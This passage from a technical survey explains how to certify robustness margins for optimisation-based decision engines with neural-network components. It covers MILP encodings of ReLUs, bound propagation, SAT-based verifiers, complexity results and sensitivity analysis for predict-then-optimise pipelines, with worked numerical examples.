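# Certified robustness margins for optimisation-based decision systems with learned components

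## What is a decision engine with a learned component, and what is its robustness margin?

Mathematical optimisation searches for the best choice, as measured by an objective function, among those that satisfy a set of constraints. Grid operators use it to set the output of power plants, hauliers to route lorries, and aid agencies to decide which food to buy and where to send it. The field began in earnest with George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947, which solves linear programs, problems in which the objective function and constraints are all linear. When some variables must be whole numbers, such as 1 or 0 for a power plant being on or off, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). MILPs are harder to solve, but modern solvers, the programs that find optimal solutions, can handle many large ones.

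Some of the numbers a solver needs are unknown when it has to run, such as tomorrow's demand or the travel time on a road. Planners have always used predictions in their place. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) describes the classical prediction as an average over past observations. The prediction may now come from a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that are fitted to data by training. Trained models are also used in other parts of these systems. A *decision engine* here means any system that outputs a decision by solving an optimisation problem or by imitating the solution of one. The trained model inside it is its *learned component*.

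A slight change to a neural network's input can produce a radically different output. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) starts from this well-documented weakness. Users of a decision engine will therefore want to know its robustness margin, which is how far its inputs can move before the decision changes, breaks a constraint or becomes too expensive. The margin depends partly on where the trained model sits in the engine.

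### Four places for a trained model

Predict-then-optimise has long been the standard design. A model predicts the unknown quantities, and a solver then optimises as if the predictions were true. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) calls these steps the predictive and prescriptive stages. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (Tan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives transport planning as an example. The model predicts the cost of each road link from weather, congestion and demand signals, and a linear program picks the plan with the lowest predicted total cost.

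The solver changes how much a prediction error matters. A linear program has an optimum at a corner of its feasible region, and the same corner stays optimal for a cone of cost vectors. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) points out that an error within that cone does not make the decision worse, however large the error is. Near the edge of the cone, a tiny error can move the decision to a different corner, which may be far away. This is one reason why better predictions do not always lead to better decisions, a disconnect that opens Liu's (2026) tutorial, *Decision-Focused Learning*.

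An *optimisation proxy* is a model that maps inputs directly to a near-optimal decision, without using a solver at run time. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, study one for DC optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within the grid's limits, using a simplified, linear model of the network. Operators who want to assess risk in real time must solve many of these problems, and on large grids a conventional solver may be too slow. In the proxy, a neural network predicts the outputs, and repair layers then adjust them to satisfy the hard constraints, for instance by clamping every generator to its physical range. The repaired outputs are feasible but may cost more than necessary. The difference between their cost and the lowest achievable cost is the *optimality gap*.

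In a third design, the trained model becomes one of the solver's constraints. In *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021) plan food baskets for the World Food Programme from 25 commodities. The solver minimises procurement and transport costs subject to nutritional requirements. The baskets must also be palatable, but nobody has a formula for palatability, so the team trained models to predict it from 121,589 simulated baskets and required a predicted score of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The case has become something of a standard test. *PySCIPOpt-ML* (2023) reuses a simplified version as the "Palatable Diet Problem", and *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) converts the palatability score into categories and admits only good and very good baskets.

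The solver searches for cheap baskets that satisfy the constraint according to the model, even where the model is wrong. In Maragno and colleagues' tests, the mean squared error of gradient-boosted trees rose from 0.006 in validation to 0.250 on the baskets the solver chose, and that of the neural network rose from 0.001 to 0.055. Restricting the solver to baskets that resemble the training data reduced these errors to 0.017 and 0.001, respectively. Because a basket can satisfy the constraint under the model's prediction but violate it under the simulator's score, any guarantee has to specify whether it covers the prediction or the score.

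The trained model can also help an exact solver search for the best decision. MILP solvers use *branch and bound*. They drop the whole-number requirement and solve the easier linear program. If a variable that must be whole comes out at 2.4, they split the problem into two branches, one where it is at most 2 and one where it is at least 3. In a minimisation problem, each linear program gives a lower bound on the objective value within its branch, so the solver can discard any branch whose bound exceeds the value of the best decision found so far. The choice of variable to split on strongly affects running time, and the rules that give the smallest searches are often too slow to compute. *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Scavuzzo, Lodi and colleagues, 2024) surveys models that imitate such rules with less computation. The model can also provide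 a warm start, which is a complete decision from which the solver begins.

Bad advice of this kind slows the solver but cannot make it accept an inferior decision as optimal, because the limits come from exact calculations and not from the model. This protection is weaker when the solver runs out of time and returns its best decision so far, or when several decisions tie for the optimum.

### Property, perturbation set, margin

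A claim of robustness needs a *property*, a condition that the decision should meet. Birbil and Chi (2026), in *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, work with its negation, a "violation condition", and apply it to power dispatch under an emissions cap. They give two reasons for not adding the property to the solver's constraints. An outside regulator or auditor often sets it after the engine is in service, and adding it could leave some inputs with no feasible decision.

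The claim also needs a *perturbation set*, the exact set of inputs over which it is supposed to hold. For an image classifier, Tjeng and colleagues let each pixel change by at most ε while staying within the valid brightness range. For a power grid, the set may be far larger than sensor noise alone would require because demand varies widely, and Chen and colleagues deliberately verify over such wide sets.

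A *robustness certificate* is a proof that the property holds for every input in the perturbation set. Let the set grow around the nominal input x₀, and write U(r) for the set of size r. The *robustness margin* is the largest r for which the property still holds everywhere in U(r), and a *certified margin* is a proved lower limit on it. Three properties recur, and each has its own margin:

- The *decision margin* is the margin for the property that the decision stays the same.
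- The *feasibility margin* is the margin for the property that the decision breaks no constraint.
- The *regret margin* is the margin for the property that the excess cost, or regret, stays under a stated limit.

In a linear program with predicted costs, edges lead from the chosen corner to neighbouring corners. Each edge k has a direction δₖ and a *reduced cost* sₖ, the rate at which the total cost rises along it. The corner is optimal as long as no reduced cost is negative. Zhang and colleagues give the distance from the predicted cost vector to the nearest cost vector where sₖ falls to zero as sₖ/‖δₖ‖. The decision margin is the smallest of these distances.

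When the system includes a neural network, there is usually no such formula, and finding the margin means solving an optimisation problem. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's output. Another approach is to fix the perturbation size and look for the worst violation within it. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) does this with a MILP whose optimal value is below zero exactly when the network is robust at that size. Solving the fixed-size problem repeatedly in a binary search over sizes gives the margin. For an optimisation proxy, Chen and colleagues maximise c(x, f(x)) − Φ(x) over all permitted inputs x, where f(x) is the proxy's decision, c is its cost and Φ(x) is the lowest achievable cost.

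### Proofs, failed attacks and estimates

A solver bounds the worst-case violation from below and above. It searches for inputs that cause violations, and the largest violation it has found is the *found bound*. It also solves an easier problem that includes every real case and some impossible ones. The resulting limit, which no input in the set can exceed, is the *proved bound*. Optimisers call these the primal and dual bounds. If the tolerated violation is above the proved bound, the engine is certified, even if the search has not finished. If it is below the found bound, the search has already found a counterexample. If it is between the two, the answer is not yet known.

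The interval between what an attack finds and what a proof guarantees can be wide. Tjeng and colleagues measured the share of test images that a small handwritten-digit classifier would mislabel under some permitted perturbation. A strong attack, which follows the network's gradients to search for a mistake, succeeded on 39.22% of the images. The best earlier proof showed that the share was at most 62.49%. Their MILP solver found the exact share to be 48.98%, so the attack had missed errors on about one test image in ten.

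An attack gives an upper limit on the margin, and a proof gives a lower limit. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports certified margins 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper limit from an attack, on digit classifiers with ordinary or attack-based training. The gap alone does not show which limit is far from the true margin. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact margins for other small digit networks and found that, when each pixel could change independently, the best certified margin was less than half the exact one.

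A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, and it may also return "unknown". A *sound* verifier never certifies a false property. A *complete* verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if given enough time. Under a time limit it may still return "unknown", although a longer limit lets it answer more questions. Incomplete verifiers enclose the network's possible outputs in bounds that are quick to compute, but *FAME* (2026) notes that these bounds may be too loose to prove a true property, in which case the verifier returns "unknown".

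An attack that fails to find a counterexample does not certify robustness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) illustrates this with a narrower definition of completeness, under which a verifier need only return "true" whenever the property is true. A search that returns "true" whenever it finds no counterexample meets that definition, but it is not sound because it can also return "true" when the property is false.

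Random testing has a similar limit because it can miss rare violations. If a fraction ν of inputs violates the property, M independent tests all pass with probability (1 − ν)^M. At a violation rate of 0.3%, a thousand tests would find no violations about one time in twenty. Birbil and Chi prove that the number of samples needed to detect violations grows in inverse proportion to the violation rate. With normally distributed noise and a violation boundary five standard deviations away, they estimate that about 3.4 million runs are needed, each requiring an optimisation solve.

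For engines that are linear throughout, they instead offer a formula for the violation rate, which they also call a "certificate". The formula gives a probability under an assumed noise distribution, up to an error term, and is useful only if that error is smaller than the rate itself. A certificate in the sense used here covers every input in the set, however unlikely. Conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to build prediction sets that contain the truth at a guaranteed average rate, also gives a probabilistic guarantee rather than a certificate in this sense.

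### Misreading the world, and the world moving

Inputs can go wrong in two ways. First, the input can be inaccurate even though actual conditions haven't changed, because a sensor drifts or a model mispredicts a cost. Zhang and colleagues' regret measures the effect of this kind of error. It is the true cost of the decision based on the predicted costs, minus the true cost of the best decision. Second, the input can be accurate when the decision is made, but conditions can then change, which changes the cost of a decision that is already fixed. Tan and colleagues mention a traffic accident that happens after the vehicle has left.

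With z(x) for the decision the engine makes on reading x, and C(z, x) for what decision z costs when the truth is x, the two regrets are:

- Misreading: C(z(x′), x₀) − the lowest cost at x₀
- Moving: C(z(x₀), x′) − the lowest cost at x′

For example, an engine might have to buy one delivery from supplier A or supplier B. B charges a flat 3. A charges 2 + max(0, x − 1), where x is a fuel index, so A adds a surcharge once the index passes 1. (The function max(0, ·) is a standard building block of neural networks, so A's price could be the output of a very small one.) The index is currently 1, so A charges 2 and the engine picks A.

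Suppose the true index x is 1, but the engine misreads it. The two prices are equal at x = 2, and any higher reading sends the order to B, so the decision margin is 2 − 1 = 1. Because the true index is still 1, wrongly choosing B costs the buyer an extra 3 − 2 = 1, however large the error in the reading. A buyer who tolerates a regret of 1 can therefore accept this mistake.

Suppose instead that the engine reads x = 1 correctly, orders from A, and the index then rises. There is no regret until x = 2, because A is still cheaper. Above that, the excess cost grows with the index. At x = 2.5, A costs 3.5 and B costs 3, so the excess is 0.5. The regret margin at a limit of 0.5 is therefore 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. A spending cap of 3.2 adds a feasibility margin of 1.2, because A's price reaches the cap at x = 2.2.

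| Property | Engine misreads x | x moves after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Decision stays the same | 1 | no limit |
| Regret at most 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Regret at most 1 | no limit | 2 |
| Spending at most 3.2 | no limit | 1.2 |

Misreading gives the smaller margin for a regret limit of 0.5, and moving gives the smaller margin for the spending cap, so neither column is safe to quote for both. Some engines re-solve once the new value is known, as in Birbil and Chi's model. An exact solver with correct inputs then has no regret, but its new decision may still break an outside rule such as the emissions cap.

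The figures also depend on the perturbation set. Suppose a model predicts the two prices directly rather than through a fuel index. From the true pair (2, 3), the nearest point at which the prices are equal is (2.5, 2.5), at a straight-line distance of about 0.71. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the same distance, 1/√2, because the reduced cost of switching to B is 1 and the edge direction (−1, 1) has length √2. If the set instead allows each price its own error of up to r, the decision margin drops to 0.5.

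A buyer therefore learns very little from hearing that this engine is robust to errors of size 1. A robustness claim is meaningful only if it specifies the property, the perturbation set and the situation.

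## How does a solver prove a statement about a neural network?

Once a claim specifies its property and its perturbation set, a solver can try to prove it. Most verifiers work on networks made of *ReLUs* (rectified linear units). Each ReLU takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, x, and outputs max(0, x), which is x when x is positive (the ReLU is active) and 0 when x is negative (the ReLU is inactive). Fixing the state of every ReLU turns the network into a linear function, so the network is piecewise linear, with one piece for each combination of states that some input can produce.

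A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main methods work:

f(z) = max(0, z) − 2 max(0, z − 0.5), for z from −1 to 1

Below z = 0, both ReLUs are inactive and f is 0. From 0 to 0.5, only the first is active and f equals z. Above 0.5, both are active and f equals 1 − z. The highest value of f is therefore 0.5, at z = 0.5.

Suppose a user wants a proof that f never exceeds 0.6. A solver could use a linear program to find the maximum on each linear piece of f, then check that none exceeds 0.6. But k ReLUs have up to 2^k combinations of states, and even a small digit classifier has several hundred ReLUs. A practical verifier therefore has to prove the bound for most combinations without examining each one.

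### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

The MILP method hands the whole question to a general-purpose solver. The weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need work. For each one, the modeller needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on its input x over the perturbation set. If u is at most 0, the ReLU is inactive throughout the set and its output is 0. If l is at least 0, it is active throughout and its output is x. Tjeng and colleagues call such ReLUs *stable*. An *unstable* ReLU, whose input can take either sign, gets a binary variable a, equal to 1 when it is active and 0 when it is inactive, and four inequalities for its output y:

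- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

When a = 0, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≤ u·a leave only y = 0. When a = 1, y ≥ x and y ≤ x − l(1 − a) leave only y = x.

The solver then maximises the quantity that the property limits, here f. The encoding is exact, so a solver that finishes returns the true maximum, apart from rounding errors. The perturbation set must have flat sides, or be a union of such shapes, and the property must consist of linear inequalities.

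The limits l and u matter because branch and bound starts by dropping the whole-number requirement, which lets a take any value between 0 and 1. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, give a direct proof that the four inequalities then describe a triangle, bounded by y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

This last line runs from the ReLU's output at l to its output at u. Wider limits make a larger triangle, which allows more outputs that the real ReLU cannot produce.

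In the example, f = y₁ − 2y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the two ReLUs. The first ReLU has limits −1 and 1, which give y₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2. The relaxed problem reaches its maximum at z = 0.5, with y₁ = 0.75 and y₂ = 0, which proves that f is at most 0.75. The real y₁ at that point is 0.5, so the triangle relaxation overestimates it by 0.25. Limits of −10 and 10 would also be valid for the first ReLU, but the relaxation would then prove only that f is at most 5.25.

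Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. With their tightest limits, the main solve took 0.08 seconds per image on average and explored about two nodes of the search tree. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of the two magnitudes, the solve took 133 seconds and explored about 1,279 nodes. Including the time to compute the limits, the total rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

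Tight limits also take time to compute. Interval arithmetic is the fastest method. It takes the worst value of each incoming number separately, even if no single input could produce all of those values at once. In the example, it gives y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 0.5, so f is at most 1. Solving a linear program for each limit is slower but gives tighter limits. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for ReLUs that might still be unstable, which more than halved the time spent computing limits.

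The number of unstable ReLUs predicts verification time much better than network size does. Tjeng and colleagues compared two classifiers with identical architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. One was trained to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case error, and about 121 of its ReLUs were possibly unstable for a typical image. The other was trained on adversarial examples and had about 546. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image for the first classifier and 136 seconds for the second.

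### Splitting

A relaxed maximum of 0.75 cannot prove a limit of 0.6, so the solver has to branch. At the relaxed optimum, the first ReLU's binary variable equals 0.75, and the solver splits the problem into one case where it is 0 and one where it is 1:

- If the first ReLU is inactive, then z ≤ 0 and y₁ = 0, so f is at most 0.
- If it is active, then z ≥ 0 and y₁ = z. The relaxed maximum is now 0.5, at z = 0.5.

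The two cases cover every input, and neither allows f above 0.5. The limit of 0.6, unprovable before the split, now has a proof.

The second ReLU is still unstable when z ≥ 0, but the solver doesn't have to split it. Increasing y₂ lowers f, so maximising f puts y₂ on the lower edges of its triangle, where the triangle matches the real ReLU. Splitting the second ReLU instead of the first would also have worked, but it would have taken one more step. For z ≤ 0.5, the old limits on the first ReLU still allow y₁ = 0.75. The first ReLU's input can no longer exceed 0.5, so the solver has to lower u to match, which brings the maximum down to 0.5. Recomputing limits after a split can therefore matter as much as the split.

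### Propagating linear bounds

A linear program for a large network is slow to solve, and branching requires solving many. Linear bound propagation uses algebra instead of a solver. It bounds each unstable ReLU above and below with straight lines, then substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until the output has a linear bound in terms of the input alone. CROWN and DeepPoly are well-known methods of this type. The upper line is the same as in the triangle relaxation. The lower line is αx, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) explains that any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid.

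For the example, substitution gives

f ≤ (z + 1)/2 − 2α(z − 0.5)

The largest value of the right-hand side over the permitted z is a proved bound. It is 1 when α = 0 and 3 when α = 1. When the slope α is 0.25, the terms in z cancel and the bound is 0.75, which matches the relaxed optimum without solving a linear program. After the split, for z ≥ 0, the right-hand side becomes z − 2α(z − 0.5), and α = 0.5 gives the exact maximum of 0.5.

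α,β-CROWN, a regular winner of the field's annual competition, automates both steps. The α in its name stands for these slopes, which it tunes for each problem, and the β for multipliers that bring the constraints from splits into the calculation. Much of its speed comes from graphics processors, which can propagate bounds for many branches in parallel.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the search built around bound propagation, which is branch and bound with propagated bounds instead of linear programs. The verifier chooses which ReLU to split using a score that estimates how much the split would help, and the property holds once no subproblem remains. If a branch has fixed the state of every ReLU and the bound still fails, the property is false, because no relaxation remains that could make the bound loose. Many verifiers also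 run attacks, which often find a counterexample much sooner.

### Searching for a contradiction

Satisfiability-based solvers search for a counterexample, which is an input z that lies between −1 and 1 and makes f(z) exceed 0.6. If they prove that no such input exists, the property holds. These solvers combine a logical search over true-or-false statements, such as "the first ReLU is active", with a solver for the arithmetic.

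Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends Dantzig's simplex method. It starts from values that satisfy the linear constraints but may violate some ReLU constraints, for instance z = 0.5 with y₁ = 0.75. It repairs y₁ to 0.5, which makes f too small to exceed 0.6, so it adjusts another value, and so on. It splits a ReLU into its two states only after several failed repairs. This is meant to avoid splitting most ReLUs.

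Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, alternates between logical search and bound propagation, as Shmuel and Katz describe. NeuralSAT uses conflict-driven learning, a technique from solvers for pure logic. When a combination of ReLU states is impossible, NeuralSAT identifies which states caused the conflict and records a rule that excludes that combination. In the example, it could learn that the second ReLU is never active while the first is inactive. In a large network, one such rule can eliminate many branches.

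The three families of verifier have grown more alike over time. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) presents MILP as the successor to an older combination of logic and linear programming that produced too many branches. Modern verifiers in all three families relax the problem, tighten its limits and split it into cases. Marabou can also export its problems as MILPs.

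None of these solvers is fast on every network. Liao and colleagues tested several on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 ReLUs, where at most 90% of the images could be robust. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, Marabou 2.0 verified 28% of the images and a full MILP verified 40%, and each took more than 6,000 seconds on average. α,β-CROWN also verified 40%, with a limit of 2,000 seconds and an average of about 1,000.

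### The worst case

Theory gives a reason to expect such failures. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, study whether some permitted input leads to a specified set of outputs. If those outputs are the ones that violate the statement, such an input is a counterexample. The problem is NP-complete, so a positive answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, but no known algorithm finds the answer quickly in every case.

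Sälzer and Lange's short proof that a counterexample exists is a list of which ReLUs are active. Given the list, a linear program checks whether there is a counterexample with that pattern of active ReLUs. The Reluplex paper had used the violating input as the short proof, without showing that such an input can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange's version also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed bound, a computer can try every list, and the running time grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem.

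To show that the problem is hard, Sälzer and Lange turn a logical formula into a network that has a suitable input exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. The inputs are continuous, so the construction has to force each one to be 0 or 1. It does so with the expression

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The original Reluplex proof used a different expression that failed to enforce this. The construction also contains nodes that pass a number on unchanged, but *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that two ReLUs can replace each of them, because x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

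Restricting the network or accepting an approximate answer does not make verification easy in general. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification remains hard with one hidden layer and a single output. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. It also gives evidence that having few inputs does not make the problem easy in general, because the exponent in the running time probably grows with the number of inputs. For quantised networks, which store numbers in a few bits, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a result that verifying some specifications is PSPACE-hard, which theorists believe is harder still.

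*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no complete verifier is fast on average for every starting network when small random noise is added to the weights. The proof builds networks from logical formulas, with four ReLUs for each clause, so that the gap between safe and unsafe cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses. Small noise on every weight then almost never changes the answer, so the difficulty of these cases does not depend on delicate coincidences among the weights. The simplex method is different, because random noise does destroy its hard cases, which explains why it is fast in practice despite a bad worst case.

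These theorems concern the worst network an adversary could construct, and Soltanalian says that his does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Tjeng and colleagues' results suggest that many are not, provided that most of their ReLUs are stable. But a user cannot assume that a particular network will be easy to verify, so every practical verifier needs a time limit.

### Partial MILP and multi-neuron relaxations

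Giving a solver more time often helps little. On the classifier with five layers of 100 ReLUs, Liao and colleagues raised α,β-CROWN's time limit from 10 seconds to 2,000, and the share of undecided images fell only from 57% to 50%. Each split can double the number of branches, so 200 times as much time adds only a few levels to the tree.

Their alternative, partial MILP, gives binary variables to a few ReLUs and relaxes the rest. The result is still sound because relaxing a ReLU only adds possibilities. The method goes through the network layer by layer, solving one small MILP for each neuron's lower limit and another for its upper limit. These limits tighten the problems in the next layer. For the five-layer classifier, it uses about 50 binary variables per problem in the second layer, fewer in later layers, and about 15 for the outputs.

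Whether this works depends on which ReLUs get binary variables. Liao and colleagues solve the fully relaxed problem once and measure the difference between each ReLU's relaxed output and its real output at that solution. They then estimate how much that difference affects the neuron in question. In the example above, the first ReLU's relaxed output is 0.75 and its real output is 0.5, so it scores 0.25. The second ReLU's outputs are equal, so it scores 0. Giving the first a binary variable lowers the bound by exactly 0.25, and giving one to the second changes nothing. The score can overstate the benefit of a binary variable but never understates it, so the method can safely ignore a ReLU that scores 0. In one test, it reached the same accuracy as an earlier selection rule with about a sixth of the binary variables.

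The full verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds and then applies partial MILP to the images that remain undecided. The table gives the share of each network's 100 images left undecided and the mean time per image.

| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| Digits, 8 layers of 200 | 1,600 | 54% (1,083 s) | 8% (78 s) |
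| Digits, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 50% (1,002 s) | 10% (402 s) |
| Photographs, convolutional | 16,634 | 20% (373 s) | 11% (417 s) |
| Photographs, residual | 107,496 | 0% (2 s) | 0% (2 s) |

The largest network is by far the easiest to verify. Its developers trained it with that goal, and it classifies only 29% of the images correctly. Liao and colleagues chose the other networks because they are hard to verify, so the gains are weak evidence about easy problems, which α,β-CROWN already solves in seconds.

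Multi-neuron relaxations also reduce the error, by adding constraints that link several ReLUs. The triangle treats each ReLU separately, although ReLUs in the same layer depend on the same inputs. A linking constraint can exclude combinations of values that the separate triangles allow. In the example, the constraint y₁ − 2y₂ ≤ 0.5 would finish the proof without any split. Such constraints are hard to find, since the useful one here is the statement that the solver is trying to prove.

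Generating these constraints for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz generate them for only two or three neurons at a time, which they select with a score adapted from branching rules. On their own small example, ordinary bound propagation puts the output between −0.15 and 40.1, which is not enough to prove that it is never negative. Adding eight constraints on two neurons narrows the range to between 0.1 and 26.1, which completes the proof.

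With the method added, the Marabou solver solved 301 of 344 robustness queries on digit classifiers, compared with 202 for standard Marabou. Each query had a limit of 235 minutes. A version that generated constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 94. The largest gain was on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of queries solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. Standard Marabou was faster on many easy queries because the extra constraints were unnecessary.

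Ren and colleagues speed up the search. Each split along a branch usually improves the bound, so their method uses the improvement so far to estimate how many splits a proof will need. It makes them all at once, then searches backwards if it has made too many. On 500 problems with networks of 512 ReLUs or more, it took 17% to 29% less time on average than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network, although some problems took up to 17% longer. It settled 385 of the 500 problems within 1,000 seconds, compared with 371 for α,β-CROWN.

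### From one proof to a margin

Each of these methods checks one perturbation set at a time, so one way to find a robustness margin is a binary search over the set's size. The search works because a proof for one size also holds for every smaller size, and a counterexample for one size is also a counterexample for every larger size.

Take the nominal input z = 0 in the example and the property that f is at most 0.4. The true margin is 0.4, because f equals z between 0 and 0.5. A complete verifier starting with the range from 0 to 1 would proceed as follows:

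| Radius tested | Result | Margin lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | counterexample | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | proof | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | proof | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | counterexample | 0.375 and 0.4375 |

Each further answer halves the interval. An incomplete verifier can run the same procedure, but its failure to find a proof does not mean that a counterexample exists. Suppose the limit on f is 0.6, which f never reaches. The triangle relaxation without splits proves the property only up to a radius of 0.7. The certified margin is then 0.7, although no input between −1 and 1 violates the property.

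The user can also compute the margin directly, by minimising the distance from the nominal input to a counterexample. In the example, the solver finds the z closest to 0 at which f reaches 0.4, and returns a margin of 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues formulate this as a single optimisation problem, and the common measures of distance need no additional binary variables. But the distance to the nearest counterexample is not known in advance, so the limits on each ReLU may have to cover a much larger set of inputs. In their test at a fixed radius, computing the limits over all valid images instead of only the perturbation set raised the mean solve time from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

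Either method may run out of time. If the query at 0.375 had timed out, the user would know only that the margin is at least 0.25 and less than 0.5, so the certified margin would be 0.25. Counting the timeout as a failure is safe because it can only make the certified margin smaller, but counting it as a success would make the claim unsound.

If a query times out, the solver still has two bounds on the worst violation, one from the worst violation it has found and one that it has proved. When the solver minimises the distance to a counterexample, the two bounds apply to the robustness margin. The nearest counterexample found so far gives an upper bound on the margin, and the proved lower bound on the distance is a certified margin.

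Timeouts tend to occur close to the true margin, where slightly loose bounds can block a proof and counterexamples are rare. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* describes a search for this margin on three digit classifiers and ten images. The search started with a coarse grid of radii, then moved inwards from both sides in steps of 0.002 until the solver exceeded its one-hour limit. Of 798 queries, 474 timed out.

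The queries in such a search differ very little, which makes warm starts attractive. Here a warm start reuses the search tree from an earlier query and the *cuts*, which are extra constraints the solver derived during that query. When only the radius changes, this study's encoding changes only in the constants on the right-hand side of its constraints. The bound at each node of the old tree is a linear function of those constants, so the solver can update the bound without solving the node again.

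Warm starts between two radii at which the network was robust cut the mean time from 538 seconds to 16 on the smallest network and from 503 to 21 on the largest, which has four layers of 256 ReLUs. They also let the solver settle 170 queries that had timed out from a cold start. Reusing a tree from a different image also reduced the mean time on the smallest network, from 1,333 seconds to 218. But when both radii had counterexamples, the mean time rose from 142 seconds to 731.

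The team used SYMPHONY, an open-source solver that nobody has compared with the best verifiers on such problems. They did not use bound propagation to tighten the limits on the ReLUs, and omitting this step probably helped the warm starts. Tight limits depend on the radius and are coefficients of the binary variables in the encoding, so changing the radius would change those coefficients as well as the constants. The solver would then have to recompute the old bounds that were no longer valid.

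## If the network only predicts the solver's inputs, can the final decision be certified?

The methods above prove statements about a network's outputs. In a predict-then-optimise engine, those outputs are the solver's inputs, so a proof about them does not certify the decision. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023), for example, describes how a MILP can find the exact worst-case shift in a small network's electricity demand forecast. The operator would still have to work out how that shift affects the dispatch. The survey *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) criticises predict-then-optimise for neglecting how sensitive optimal decisions are to prediction errors.

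### The cone of costs that leave a decision optimal

Take a solver that minimises cᵀz over a fixed feasible set, where c is the vector of predicted costs, and suppose that it picks the corner z*. If the prediction changes to c′, the decision stays optimal as long as no other feasible z is cheaper:

c′ᵀ(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every feasible z

If two cost vectors satisfy these inequalities, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either one. The vectors that satisfy them therefore form a cone, the *optimality cone* of z*. For instance, doubling every predicted cost never changes the decision.

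The solver can verify that z* is optimal by checking only the edges that leave it, even though a linear program usually has infinitely many feasible points. For any feasible point z, the difference z − z* is a sum of steps along those edges, z − z* = t₁δ₁ + t₂δ₂ + …, where no tₖ is negative. Moving from z* to z therefore changes the objective by t₁s₁ + t₂s₂ + …, where sₖ = c′ᵀδₖ is the reduced cost of edge k. If no reduced cost is negative, no feasible point has a lower objective value than z*.

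Classical sensitivity analysis uses the same inequalities to find, for each cost coefficient, the range over which the decision stays optimal if every other coefficient is fixed. These ranges do not combine into a joint margin. In the supplier example, either price alone can move by 1 before the decision changes, but the margin is only 0.5 when both can move. A change in a network's input usually changes all of its predictions at once, so the single-coefficient ranges can badly overstate the margin.

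Hu (2026), in *Position Paper*, points out that MILPs have no such ranges in general. The optimality cone still exists, but its faces come from the edges of the convex hull of the integer solutions, and nobody has a short list of those edges. Hu describes some partial substitutes, including one method that varies a single parameter until the decision stops being optimal and another that derives conditions under which the cost rises by no more than a set tolerance. To show that an integer decision stays optimal when several parameters change together, the solver has to prove that no alternative is better.

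### Searching for a rival that wins

Let f(x) be the network's predicted costs for input x. For a linear program, the user can check one edge at a time. Each edge's direction δₖ is fixed, so the reduced cost δₖᵀf(x) is a weighted sum of the network's outputs, and any of the verifiers described above can try to prove that it stays non-negative over the perturbation set. If the corner is non-degenerate, meaning that only one basis describes it, the number of verification queries is the number of variables minus the number of equality constraints.

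For an integer decision, a single larger problem can cover all the rivals:

maximise f(x)ᵀ(z* − z) over permitted inputs x and feasible rivals z other than z*

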